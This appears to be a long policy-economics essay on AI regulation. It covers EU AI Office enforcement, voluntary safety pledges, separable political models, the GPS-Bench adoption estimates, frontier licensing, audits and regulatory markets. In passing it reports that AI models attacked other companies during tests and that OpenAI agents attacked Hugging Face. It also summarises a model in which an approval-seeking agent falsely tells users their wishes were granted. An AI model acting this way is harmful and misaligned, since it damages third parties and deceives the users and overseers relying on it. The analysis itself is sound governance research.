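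In some of the requests, the Commission asked developers about safety, including how they protect their models, whether outsiders evaluate the models and how the developers monitor them after release. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but cash.ch's headline identifies OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had admitted that their models attacked other companies during tests.

The office sent other requests, about copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies that, according to Mondaq, had not published the required summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office. Some may have had a valid reason, because models already on the market when the duties began have a transition period, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. But judging by the number of companies, a legal duty seems to have limited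 effect when nobody can impose a penalty. The number that published a summary after receiving a request would be more informative.

A request for information does not mean a company has broken the law. Public accounts up to early December describe requests and replies but no fines. A company can be fined for an incorrect or misleading answer, and if the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Four months is too short to estimate how often an investigation will lead to a penalty.

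That chance depends on the office's capacity. Suppose the office can thoroughly examine three developers a year, an examination detects 70% of violations, and 60% of detected violations lead to a full fine. If it chose at random among 30 developers, a violator's annual chance of a full fine would be about 4%. If it chose only among the five largest, a violator in that group would face a 25% chance, below the 28% needed in the earlier example. Examining four of the five each year would raise the chance to 34%.

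A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the Commission, which gives the office some independent expertise. But the office is also responsible for AI systems that developers build on their own models, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. A ban on AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images began to apply on December 2, 2026, and the office now also shares its enforcement with national authorities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, so enforcing it may take the office's attention away from model safety.

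Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said that companies under competitive pressure might release products they had not tested enough. This pressure raises C, because a developer that delays a release to comply may lose customers to a rival. A fine that deters violations when competition is weak might therefore be too small when competition intensifies.

### Promises that no law enforces

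Companies also make safety promises that no law requires. With no legal penalty, *p*F is zero, so a profit-seeking company will keep a promise only if doing so costs less than L. Its leaders may keep a more expensive promise because they believe in it, but outsiders can't be sure that they or their successors will.

A voluntary commitment can be tied to a binding law, as with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code, according to Arab48. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, but a company that abandons the code still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

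Anthropic's pledge to pause had no such legal support. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how it intends to match its safeguards to its models' capabilities, and in earlier versions the company promised to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that promise in the version that took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone would help nobody.

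Suppose a pause would cost a company $2 billion, and breaking its promise to pause would cost $800 million in lost trust. The company would break the promise. But if it had also deposited $2 billion with a third party, and expected a 70% chance of losing the deposit if it broke the promise, doing so would cost $2.2 billion on average and the company would pause.

Such a deposit would work only if the company couldn't rewrite the conditions. A company that controls its own policy can change a promise rather than break it, and probably loses less trust that way. Even SB 53, which makes large developers follow their published safety plans, lets them replace a strict plan with a weaker one. A law could require a long notice period or outside approval before such a change took effect. Another solution, suggested by Kaplan's objection, is a contract that requires each company to pause only if its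 main rivals do too, with an independent body checking that they have.

According to the Associated Press, the six companies that signed the White House accord agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. They face no penalties for breaking these commitments. President Trump presented the accord as a way for the industry to police itself and called it "morally binding". The government could strengthen it by making compliance a condition of federal contracts. The FTC might also treat a company's public claim to follow the accord as deceptive advertising if the company knowingly ignored it. Neither measure would help much if the commitments were vague or the company could choose a lenient auditor.

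The pledges to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and examine its models, could have more effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them without waiting for its rivals. He called this the first of three steps, followed by industry coordination and global cooperation on the speed of AI development. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment.

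Each company could make these pledges binding by signing a contract that gives evaluators access to unreleased models and internal test results, and bars the company from dismissing them during a training run. Someone other than the company should choose and pay the evaluators. The contract should also say whom they may tell about a problem. An evaluator who can report a failed test to the AI Office increases the chance that a violation leads to a fine. One who may speak only to the company's executives does not raise *p*, although the executives may still act on the warning.

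## How can political constraints be added to a model without making it unsolvable?

A complete model of the audit duty would include what audits achieve, what developers spend to weaken the bill, how a governor bargains, whether companies obey, and how each of these affects the others. Few people could solve it on paper. A computer could simulate it, but the model would have so many parameters that an analyst could get almost any answer by adjusting them. Modellers therefore try to keep politics and technology in separate parts of the model, linked by only a few numbers.

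### What separability means

A model is separable if an analyst can solve its political and technical parts separately and then combine the answers. For the audit duty, the political part might estimate the chance that a legislature passes a rule of a given strictness, while the technical part estimates how much good the rule does once in force. An interface variable is a quantity that one part passes to the other.

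Solving the parts separately is exact only if the interface variables contain all the information each part needs from the other, and the combined answer doesn't change those variables. If the political part gives a rule a 60% chance of adoption, but adopting it would change the next bill's chances, the separate parts leave out that effect.

Solving the political and technical parts of a model separately keeps large problems manageable. With 1,000 political scenarios and 1,000 technical ones, a joint model has a million combinations to work through, while two separate parts have 2,000 cases in total. This also makes it easier to trace a result to its cause. If the expected benefit of a proposal falls after an election, the analyst can check whether the political part alone explains the fall. Specialists can also test each part independently. Political scientists can compare predicted chances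 of adoption with what happened to real bills, and engineers can try out audits on AI models with known faults.

### Multiplying by the chance of adoption

The simplest construction multiplies the benefit of a rule in force by the chance that a government adopts it. Let that chance be 1 − *ks*, where *k* measures the strength of the opposition. If *k* is 0, any rule passes. If *k* is 1, the full duty never does. With W(s) = 10s − 5s², as before, the expected benefit of proposing a rule is

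V(s) = (1 − *k*s)(10s − 5s²)

The table uses *k* = 0.8.

| Strictness proposed | Chance of adoption | Benefit if adopted | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 2.19 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 40% | 4.69 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 20% | 5 | 1 |

The slope of V is 10 − 26s + 12s², which reaches zero at s = 0.5. At that point, raising strictness by another 0.01 would add about 1.3% to the benefit and take about 1.3% off the chance of adoption. The full duty would bring the most benefit if adopted, but it has the lowest V of the four rules in the table.

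If opposition falls to *k* = 0.4, the best proposal's strictness rises to about 0.74 and its expected benefit to about 3.28. Most of the gain would occur even if the proposal stayed at 0.5, because its chance of adoption would rise from 60% to 80%, bringing its expected benefit to 3. Raising strictness adds the remaining 0.28.

Here lobbying, elections and vetoes all affect the result through the interface variable *k*, so an analyst who learns that a hostile super PAC has closed can lower *k* without studying audits again. The technical part can also change independently. If a new testing method doubled W at every level of strictness, the best proposal would stay at 0.5 and its expected benefit would double to 4.5.

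That independence is only partial. If the social cost of audits were 10s² instead of 5s², the best proposal at *k* = 0.8 would fall to about 0.37. But developers would bear part of the extra cost and would probably fight harder, which would raise *k*. The analyst would have to estimate *k* again before trusting the result.

The construction also assumes that the proposal either passes whole or fails, and that failure leaves no rule. Suppose instead that a rule of 0.2, worth 1.8, is already in force and would survive a failed attempt to replace it. The best proposal rises from 0.5 to about 0.61 because less is now lost if it fails. A token rule had the opposite effect in the veto model because it reduced what the governor would accept. The results differ because *k* is held fixed here.

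### Limits, weights and games solved backwards

A feasibility constraint replaces the gradual fall in the chance of adoption with a sharp limit. Suppose a duty of strictness s costs developers 4s, and the government can impose a loss of up to 2.4 before opposition sinks the bill. It then chooses s = 0.6, which is worth 4.2. The shadow price of the limit is the extra benefit to society per unit of loosening, for a small change. Here it is 1, so raising the limit from 2.4 to 2.5 would allow s = 0.625 and add about 0.1 to the benefit. If the limit were 3.6, the government would choose s = 0.9 and the shadow price would be only 0.25, so winning over another opponent would do a quarter as much good. This method suits hard thresholds, such as the 60 votes a bill needs in the Senate, better than vague ideas of what is politically possible.

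Another construction puts political weights in the government's objective. In Grossman and Helpman's model, a government that puts weight *a* on public welfare chooses a strictness of 1 − 0.4/*a*, so at *a* = 1 it also chooses 0.6. The two constructions agree whenever the shadow price equals 1/*a*, but they differ in how the government responds to better technology. If a new testing method doubled W, a government that weighs welfare against contributions would raise strictness to 0.8, while one constrained by a fixed limit would stay at 0.6. An analyst can choose between them by checking whether governments have adopted stricter rules when the rules worked better.

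In a two-stage game, the government sets a rule and developers respond. The analyst first works out how developers would respond to every possible rule, then finds the government's best rule given those responses. Suppose complying with a rule of strictness s costs a developer 4s, and breaking it brings an expected penalty of 3.2. Developers comply up to a strictness of 0.8 and ignore anything stricter. The government chooses 0.8, worth 4.8, because a rule of strictness 1 would achieve nothing.

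| Construction | Interface variable | Assumption it needs | Best strictness | Best strictness if W doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption | *k* | The chance depends only on strictness and *k* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Feasibility constraint | The largest loss the government can impose | Everything below the limit passes and nothing above it does | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Political weights | *a* | The government trades welfare for contributions at a fixed rate | 0.6 | 0.8 |
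| Two-stage game | Developers' response to each rule | Developers act only after the rule is final | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Analysts can combine these constructions. With *k* = 0.8, the best proposal is 0.5. Developers would obey anything up to 0.8, so the compliance limit does not change the result. If the expected penalty were only 1.6, developers would not obey a proposal above 0.4. The best proposal would then be 0.4, with an expected benefit of about 2.18.

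Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, use a sequential game to study legal exemptions for open-source AI. A regulator sets an openness threshold and penalizes a producer whose general-purpose model falls below it. The producer chooses how open to make the model, and a specialist then chooses how much to invest in adapting it. Qiu and colleagues solve the game backwards, finding the specialist's best investment for each degree of openness and using it to find the producer's best choice. The producer may make the model just open enough to get the exemption. Whether a higher threshold or penalty would change the producer's decision depends on the model's initial quality.

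The model treats the threshold and the penalty as given, so it leaves out the politics of setting them. Yet developers have a stake in how "open source" is defined, and Qiu and colleagues note that the industry favors a lenient definition. A modeller could add a legislature that chooses the threshold under pressure from developers. To model that choice, the only result needed from the existing game is how producers respond to each threshold.

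### Parts that move at different speeds

When two parts of a model affect each other but one changes much faster, an analyst can hold the slow part fixed, work out where the fast part settles, and use that result to calculate how the slow part changes. For example, developers might adjust to an audit duty within months, while legislators revise it every five years. The method requires the fast part to settle before the slow part has changed much.

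How the analyst summarises the fast part also matters. Suppose compliance swings between two levels, so that the duty works as if its strictness were 0.2 half the time and 1 the other half. The average strictness is 0.6, which would give a benefit of W(0.6) = 4.2. But the average benefit is only 3.4, halfway between W(0.2) = 1.8 and W(1) = 5. Passing on the average strictness would give the exact average benefit only if W were a straight line.

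Lewis-Sandy (2026), in *The Two Genie Game*, separates timescales in a formal model of AI auditing. Users choose between two AI agents. One is trained to win approval and tells users it has granted their wishes whether or not it has. The other audits each request for harm, and may ask questions, suggest a change or refuse. Users learn fairly quickly how their own agent behaves, but switch agents more slowly. Lewis-Sandy therefore assumes that learning settles between switches and uses its average. This averaging introduces no error because users' satisfaction is linear in what they have learned. Lewis-Sandy assumes the gap between the two speeds rather than deriving it from anything more basic.

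"Adoption" in this model means users switching to the audited agent, not a legislature passing a law. Once the share of users with the audited agent exceeds a critical level, that agent almost certainly takes over, but below that level the community drifts back to the agent that seeks approval.

An agent can take over without making the community better off. Suppose the audit counts only deceit, while the community cares equally about deceit and greed. If the audited agent causes 2 units less harm from deceit and 3 units more from greed, the audit shows an improvement of 2, but the community is worse off by 1. Users may still switch to the agent if it is useful enough to them personally, though Lewis-Sandy finds that it would have to be much more useful than its rival. Once everyone uses it, nobody has another agent to compare it with, so the mistake doesn't correct itself.

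Lewis-Sandy has no explicit regulator, and its audit is fixed. Nobody votes on the audit, lobbies to weaken it or pays a penalty for failing it, and developers don't redesign their agents in response. A modeller could add a government's adoption decision without rebuilding the rest of the model. Suppose 20% of users have the audited agent, the tipping point is 40%, and a temporary mandate of strictness *s* would raise the share by 50 percentage points times *s*. A mandate of strictness 0.4 would reach the tipping point and, with *k* = 0.8, have a 68% chance of passing. A weaker mandate would be more likely to pass but have no lasting effect, while a much stricter one would be less likely to pass and add little benefit.

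### When politicians' incentives can be handled separately

*Political Economy of Mechanisms* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2008) shows how to add a political constraint to an economic model through a single number. In the model, a self-interested politician controls everything the economy produces. He could take it all, but voters would then remove him. Voters therefore have to leave him enough future income that he gains more by not taking everything. Acemoglu and colleagues call this requirement the sustainability constraint.

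Suppose the economy produces 100 a year and the politician receives the same payment every year. If he values next year's money at 90% of this year's, a permanent payment of 10 is worth 100 to him, just enough to deter him from stealing the year's output. If he values it at 50%, the payment has to be 50. The payment also has to rise with output, because there is more to steal. In the first case, citizens keep 90 of every extra 100 they produce, as if they faced a 10% tax, so they work less.

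The shadow price of the sustainability constraint measures this loss. Citizens can reduce the loss by promising the politician higher payments later, since a payment due in ten years discourages theft in all the years before it. If the politician is at least as patient as the citizens, the shadow price eventually falls to zero. He still gets paid, but the payment no longer discourages work. If he is less patient than the citizens, the loss never disappears. Politicians who look only to the next election are probably closer to this less patient case.

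Citizens may also need incentives. A tax authority can't see how productive each person could be, so the tax system has to give people a reason to work. *Markets Versus Governments* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2006) showed that this doesn't make the model much harder, and *Dynamic Mirrlees Taxation under Political Economy Constraints* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2010) later proved that incentives for politicians can be separated from incentives for individuals. The politician can steal only from the total, so the tax schedule affects the temptation to steal only through total consumption and work. An analyst can therefore find the best tax schedule for any given totals, and then use only those totals in the political part of the model.

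This suggests that a similar separation would work for the audit duty if legislators respond only to the industry's total loss. Engineers could then look for the audit that imposes the smallest loss for a given improvement in safety, and pass only that loss to the political part of the model. If one developer is a major donor, the political part must also include that company's share of the loss, because legislators will care about it too.

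### When today's rule changes tomorrow's politics

Acemoglu and Robinson (2013), in *Economics versus Politics*, warn against separating economics from politics too readily, because a policy can correct a market failure and still make society worse off by shifting political power. For example, trade unions can push wages above the competitive level, so economists often advise limiting their power to raise wages. But higher wages are a main reason workers join, so this could weaken unions, which have also balanced the political influence of employers and helped bring about democracy in several countries.

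Mining is another example. When many people dig for the same gold, each leaves less for the others, so it may be efficient to give one large company exclusive rights. In Australia in the 1850s, anyone could get a licence for 30 shillings a month, and the many small miners became an organised political force that helped democracy develop. In Sierra Leone, large and very profitable diamond interests concentrated power instead.

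Acemoglu and Robinson express the argument in a model with two periods. Today's policy, x₁, affects the balance of power tomorrow, p₂, which affects tomorrow's policy, x₂. The best policy today satisfies

W₁′(x₁) + W₂′(x₂) × (change in x₂ per unit of p₂) × (change in p₂ per unit of x₁) = 0

W₁′ and W₂′ are the changes in welfare from a small change in each period's policy. Ordinary economic advice is to set W₁′ to zero and ignore the rest. That is correct if today's policy doesn't affect future power, or if power doesn't affect future policy. It is also nearly correct if tomorrow's policy will be close to the best one anyway, since small departures from the best policy barely reduce welfare.

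The two papers are compatible because they start from different assumptions. In the 2008 model, voters can dismiss the politician every year whatever policy he has followed, so policy changes how much there is to steal but not who holds power. Acemoglu and Robinson drop that assumption, so policy can also change who holds power. They don't estimate how often this political effect outweighs the economic one, and they describe their historical cases as mainly illustrative. Their most practical advice is to scrutinize most closely the policies that strengthen already dominant groups. An audit duty with high fixed costs and no exemption for small developers would be an example.

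Developers' profits could create this kind of feedback. Suppose the legislature considers a new audit bill each year, each rule lasts one year, and opposition starts at *k* = 0.8. A rule of 0.5 would leave opposition unchanged. A rule of 0.7 would cut profits so much that developers could afford less lobbying, and *k* would fall to 0.4 the next year. Considered alone, the stricter proposal is worse, with an expected benefit of 2 instead of 2.25. Over two years, it is better:

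- Proposing 0.5 in the first year yields 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5.
- Proposing 0.7 has a 44% chance of success. Success yields 4.55 in the first year and 3.28 in the second, while failure yields only 2.25 in the second. The expected total is about 4.71.

A strict rule could also raise *k* if it leaves developers less money for lobbying but gives them more reason to lobby, and the second effect is larger. But developers that have already paid for audits may want to extend the duty to their rivals.

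A rule that prevents incidents also prevents the public anger that would help to pass the next rule. Suppose that without a rule there is a 50% chance of a serious incident each year, that a rule of strictness s reduces this to 50% × (1 − s), and that an incident would lower *k* from 0.8 to 0.4 the following year. Including this feedback changes the best proposal only from 0.50 to 0.49, so an analyst could safely ignore it in this example. Polls moved little after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which suggests that incidents may affect voters less than the example assumes.

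Companies can also act before a rule exists. Suppose the duty covers only models released after it takes effect, and developers rush out more models when they think adoption is more likely. If an adoption probability of A reduces the rule's benefit by a fraction A/2, a 60% chance of adoption reduces it by 30%. The proposal at 0.5 is then worth about 1.58 instead of 2.25. Early action can also help the public, even if the bill fails, because a developer that expects audits may improve its record-keeping in advance.

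### A technology nobody uses

A rule can depend on technologies that exist but that nobody uses. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, study two people, Alice and Bob, who each choose an AI model to bargain for them. A regulator sets the rules of the market, such as what each side knows and whether the models may exchange messages. In one example, the regulator wants the fairest outcome:

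1. With four models available, the regulator picks a market with a fairness score of 1.00, where Alice earns 0.49 and Bob earns 0.50.
2. Alice releases a fifth model. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it, and fairness would fall to 0.976.
3. The regulator switches to a different market, where fairness is 0.990.
4. Under the new rules neither side uses the fifth model, but Alice now earns 0.52 and Bob 0.46.

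Alice gains from a product that nobody uses, because the regulator changed the rules to stop her from using it. Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect.

To see how often the Poisoned Apple effect might occur, they used data from 80,100 simulated games of bargaining, trade and persuasion among 13 language models. They added each missing model to every possible set of two or more available models, which gave more than 50,000 comparisons for each type of game and each goal of the regulator. Many of these releases helped one side and hurt the other, and the effect accounted for up to about three in ten of those cases, depending on the game and the goal. After roughly half of all releases, the regulator's old rules were no longer the best.

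Letting the regulator ban one model made the problem worse. In bargaining games with a regulator that wanted fairness, this raised the rate from 25.0% to 40.6%. A new release could now change both the market rules and which model the regulator banned. When the regulator could ban many models, the rate eventually fell.

These figures show that the effect can arise with real language models, but not that any company has exploited it. The 13 models include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind current systems. The simulated regulator knows exactly what would happen under every rule, and Shapira and colleagues don't model a developer's decision to release a product. A real developer would have to predict the regulator's reaction well enough to profit from it.

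The result still shows a weakness in separable models whose political part takes as input only what people use. Market data would show no users for Alice's new AI model, so an analyst relying on them could not explain why the rules had changed. The political part must also take as input which AI models are available and what people would do with them under each rule. Similarly, a developer facing an audit duty might prepare a site for a data center abroad, never build there, and still get a weaker rule because the government believes the developer could leave.

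### How to test for feedback

In Acemoglu and Robinson's equation, a rule has feedback through political power only if it changes someone's power to influence later rules and that power changes what governments do. If an analyst finds that either link is clearly missing, the political part of the model doesn't need to track that effect.

If both answers might be yes, the analyst can check whether the feedback is large enough to matter:

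1. Solve the two parts separately and record the best proposal.
2. Estimate how each interface variable would change if the proposal passed, and if it failed.
3. Solve the model again with those changes included.
4. Compare the change in the best proposal with the error that already exists in the estimates.

Suppose the best estimate of *k* is 0.8, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. Even without feedback, the best proposal then lies between about 0.46 and 0.55. Feedback in the incident example moves it by only 0.01, which is small compared with that range. In the profit example, feedback moves it to 0.7, well outside the range, so the separate model gives the wrong advice.

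When nobody can estimate the feedback, an analyst can calculate how large it would have to be to justify a stricter first proposal. Raising the first proposal from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers its expected benefit in the first year by about 0.07. The total expected benefit over two years is higher only if adopting the stricter rule would reduce *k* from 0.8 to below about 0.735. People who know the legislature may find it easier to judge whether a drop of that size is plausible than to give a value for *k*.

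A researcher could estimate how rules affect political power by comparing the lobbying of companies just above and just below the $500 million revenue thresholds in the state laws, before and after the duties begin. If companies above the threshold changed their lobbying more than those below it, the rule probably caused the difference. But few AI developers have revenues close to $500 million, and some might stay below the threshold on purpose, so the comparison could detect only a large effect. The effect of lobbying on the text of a law is harder to measure because lobbying filings don't show what the money achieved.

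Neither comparison would reveal a Poisoned Apple. To find one, the analyst has to remove each unused option from the model in turn and check whether the government then chooses a different rule.

### The smallest repair

An analyst who finds important feedback may only need to pass one more number between the two parts, rather than merge them.

For feedback through profits, that number is next year's *k*. The analyst first solves the second year for each possible value of *k*, and finds that the year is worth 2.25 if *k* is 0.8 and 3.28 if *k* is 0.4. The analyst then includes these values in the first year's payoff, which is how the stricter proposal came out ahead in the example. The technical part doesn't change. If *k* could take ten values, the political part would contain ten second-year problems, still far fewer than a joint model would require.

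Feedback through incidents needs a similar link, from the technical part's estimate of how often incidents occur to next year's *k*. Representing a Poisoned Apple requires passing more information, because the political part needs the predicted outcome under each rule for every set of available AI models. Shapira and colleagues could calculate these outcomes for 13 models, but the number of sets doubles with each model added.

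When companies act early, the chance of adoption affects the benefit of the rule within the same year, so the analyst has to include the developers' reaction in the benefit curve before choosing the strictness. Solving the parts in turn, and passing the results back and forth until they stop changing, can miss the best proposal. In the example of rushed releases, a 60% chance of adoption reduces the benefit of every rule by 30%, so this method still selects a strictness of 0.5, where the chance of adoption is 60%, and stops there. A rule of about 0.59 is less likely to pass, so developers rush out fewer models, and its expected benefit is 1.62 instead of 1.58.

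## Which governance proposals still work when adoption and compliance are uncertain?

The appendix of *GPS-Bench* contains a model that estimates a measure's chance of adoption. Language models play politicians, voters, AI companies, security agencies and research labs. Each stakeholder judges a proposed measure by

U = α(re-election) + β(party success) + γ(economy) + δ(national security) + ε(safety)

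The weights differ between stakeholders, and ε is usually not the largest. Each stakeholder reports a stance between −2 and +2 and how much AI matters to it at the time. Another language model plays the government, gives more weight to stakeholders with more electoral power, and returns a probability of adoption.

The system's developers scored effectiveness separately, by hand, as high (0.8), medium (0.5) or low (0.2). A measure scores high if it supplies the safeguard that was missing. Voluntary commitments score low because they add no enforcement.

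| Measure | Chance of adoption | Effectiveness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI voices in robocalls | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| Election-deepfake disclosure | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Anti-discrimination audits | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Voluntary commitments by companies | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Frontier licence | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| Broad liability for AI harms | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The products measure how likely each proposal is to achieve its aim, but not how much harm it would prevent if it did. Election-deepfake disclosure scores nine times as high as a frontier licence, but the licence would still be the better proposal if the harm it addresses were more than nine times as large. Anyone who expects frontier AI to cause a catastrophe would say the harm is that large.

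The ranking also depends on the hand-coded scores. If voluntary commitments scored 0.05 for effectiveness instead of 0.2, they would rank below the licence.

### How a disaster changes the estimates

The developers also ran the adoption model under different political conditions for two proposals, a licence to train frontier models and a lighter requirement to report large training runs.

| Situation | Licence | Reporting duty |
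|---|---|---|
| AI is a minor political issue | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| An AI attack has hit the power grid | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Voters blame AI for high unemployment | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| The economy is shrinking and AI is a source of growth | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| An election is near | 0.18 | 0.62 |

The developers consider the order of these figures and the changes between situations more informative than the exact values. If there were a 10% chance of a grid attack in a given year, the licence's chance of adoption that year would be about 15% (0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.82). More than half of that comes from the case in which the attack has already happened, and a licence adopted afterwards can't prevent it.

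The 0.82 figure is untested because no comparable disaster has happened. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was much less severe than an attack on a power grid, and by December Congress had not passed even the FRONTIER Act, which is milder than a licensing requirement.

### How well the model predicted real decisions

The developers tested the adoption model on 48 real AI governance decisions from 2023 to 2025, which they described in neutral terms that didn't hint at the outcome. The model predicted 37 (77%) correctly. Its accuracy was 95% where the incentives were clear and 66% on the hard cases, which implies about 18 out of 19 and 19 out of 29.

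The model's Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.11. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who always said 50% would score 0.25 on measures that clearly passed or failed.

For measures that were still pending or had passed only in part, the developers counted any predicted probability between 0.25 and 0.75 as correct, so a noncommittal answer was enough. Many of the errors involved unexpected first movers. The model gave only a 35% chance to an anti-discrimination law in a state without a large AI industry, a description that fits Colorado's 2024 law. It gave a 62% chance to a proposed ban on software that coordinates rents, but the proposal failed.

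These decisions may have been in the language model's training data, so the developers also tested it on cases that could not have been. It correctly predicted the outcomes of all eight measures they had invented for fictional jurisdictions. They then reversed the incentives in five real cases, and each time the prediction reversed too. The prediction for a frontier-licence bill that had been vetoed rose to 0.82 when they set it a week after a catastrophic AI attack. The prediction for an election-deepfake ban that had passed fell to 0.30 when they made compliance costly and the public unaware of the problem.

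The model's predictions in the reversed cases change with the incentives, so they aren't simply repeated from the news. Real legislatures may not respond as strongly, and the reversed cases can't test this because nobody has seen what a legislature would do in them.

### Why the figures are not forecasts

The developers have replaced this adoption model with a larger benchmark. They now present the 48-case test as the history of an earlier system and don't claim that it describes the current one. Results from the newer benchmark are a reason for caution. They are reported as balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on measures that passed and on those that failed. A forecaster who knew only where a measure was proposed would score 0.86. One language model scored 0.80 when given a description of the bill and 0.89 when also given the events leading up to it. Models given only the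 titles of US bills scored between 0.51 and 0.55, hardly better than chance.

Balanced accuracy matters here because so few bills pass. The developers found 558 AI-related bills in the records of Congress since 2015, of which 14 had become law. Predicting that every bill would fail would therefore be right about 97% of the time, without identifying any that could succeed.

The possibility that a model has already read about the outcomes it is asked to predict is hard to rule out. A version of GPT-3.5 whose training data supposedly ended in September 2021 answered four of six questions about events from 2023 or later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all six. A clean test needs measures too recent for the model to have read about, but a bill counts as a failure only when its legislature adjourns, which can take two years. The developers found only three usable recent failures: one vetoed state bill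 and two withdrawn international measures. They have saved 68 predictions to check after the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

The system's own outputs differ too. A sample policy brief gives a licence a 4% chance of adoption instead of 8%, and voluntary commitments 60% instead of 85%. Carvão and colleagues describe a similar problem when some analysts score AI bills with commercial language models, whose answers vary with the prompt and the model.

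The estimates are therefore more useful for finding a proposal's weakest point than for deciding which proposal is best.

### Frontier licensing

Licensing requires a government willing to stop a developer from training or releasing a model, and an agency that can tell when it should. If both existed, simple violations would be easy to identify, since a developer either has a licence or doesn't. Adoption is the greater obstacle, and the sample brief in GPS-Bench names industry opposition, over innovation and jobs, as the main barrier to it.

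The brief recommends phasing in the licence over three years and supporting workers who have to change jobs. In the system's overall ranking, which also counts risk reduction, these changes raise the licence's score from 0.03 to 0.19. The inputs are again hand-coded, so the increase is only as reliable as the developers' judgment of how much opposition a delay would remove.

We can roughly estimate the benefit lost during a gradual phase-in with the benefit curve from the audit example, W(s) = 10s − 5s². If strictness rose evenly from 0 to 1 over three years, the average annual benefit during that time would be 3.33, compared with 5 at full strictness. A rule that lasted ten years, including the phase-in, would lose 10% of its total benefit. The loss could be much larger for frontier AI if the most dangerous models arrive during those three years.

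Instead of requiring a licence, a government could let developers proceed unless it orders them to stop. The FRONTIER Act would allow such orders in cases of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers might oppose this approach less because they wouldn't have to wait for permission. But officials would have to discover the danger in time and justify the order, whereas under a licence the developer has to show that its model is safe.

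Even a licence that passes intact can fail if someone steals the model or moves it abroad, which the brief considers the most likely way for it to fail. The brief recommends that countries share reports of large training runs and that companies renting out computing power verify their customers' identities. Each measure would need its own political support, so a complete licensing system is even less likely to pass than the licence alone.

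### Mandatory independent audits

The Illinois audit law, SB 315, shows that a US state can adopt an audit requirement for frontier developers, at least when a leading developer supports it. California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate auditors, show that legislators can approve of auditing without requiring it.

The concessions in the Illinois law reduce its benefits by different amounts. Waiting about 18 months for the first audits loses 15% of the benefit of ten years of audits, assuming audits are equally useful throughout. Exempting smaller companies loses little if only large companies build dangerous models, but much more if a small company can build one.

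Where a law already requires developers to test their models, compliance is a bigger problem than adoption. GPS-Bench describes three ways a testing requirement can fail. A test before release can miss abilities that a model gains later through further training or new tools. A developer that tests its own model can choose tests it expects to pass. And a national rule doesn't reach foreign developers. Annual audits help with the first problem and outside auditors help with the second, but a state law can do little about the third.

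Under the Illinois law, the developer hires its outside auditor, and an auditor that reports too many problems may not get the next contract. A state could instead charge developers a fee and assign the auditors itself. Suppose this raised the share of serious problems that auditors report from 50% to 80%. If the law had a 40% chance of adoption without the change, the change would be worthwhile as long as that chance stayed above 25%.

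California's approach gives up immediate protection to make a later audit requirement more practical. If the two new laws help the auditing industry grow, opponents will find it harder to argue that nobody is qualified to do the audits. Legislators would still have to pass the requirement, and until they do, developers can refuse to be audited.

### Regulatory markets

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, propose that private organisations compete to regulate AI companies under government supervision. Jack Clark was then at OpenAI and later cofounded Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar. Their system would work as follows:

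1. The government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve those results.
3. Every company that builds or uses the AI in question has to buy oversight from one of them, but can choose which one and switch later.
4. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke a regulator's licence.

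The private regulators all have to meet the government's targets, so they are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency rather than on how much safety they deliver. Clark and Hadfield hope that the prospect of profit would attract engineers and investment that a public agency could not afford.

A regulatory market differs from self-regulation because companies can't opt out and don't set the targets, so it still needs a legislature to impose a duty on the industry. Illinois requires large developers to buy an outside check, and California supervises the organisations that could provide one. A regulatory market needs both the requirement and the supervision in the same jurisdiction, along with results that the government can measure.

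The last requirement is the hardest to meet for frontier AI. A government can compare private regulators of car safety by counting accidents involving the companies each one oversees, but it can't compare regulators of frontier AI by counting catastrophes, because a bad regulator may go years without one. It would have to judge their methods, and so would need much of the expertise that the market was meant to supply.

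Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that two or three developers are too few to support a competitive market. One advantage of their proposal is that a government might supervise five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. But only six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. A government that licensed five regulators to oversee six developers would supervise almost as many organisations as before, and would no longer oversee the developers directly.

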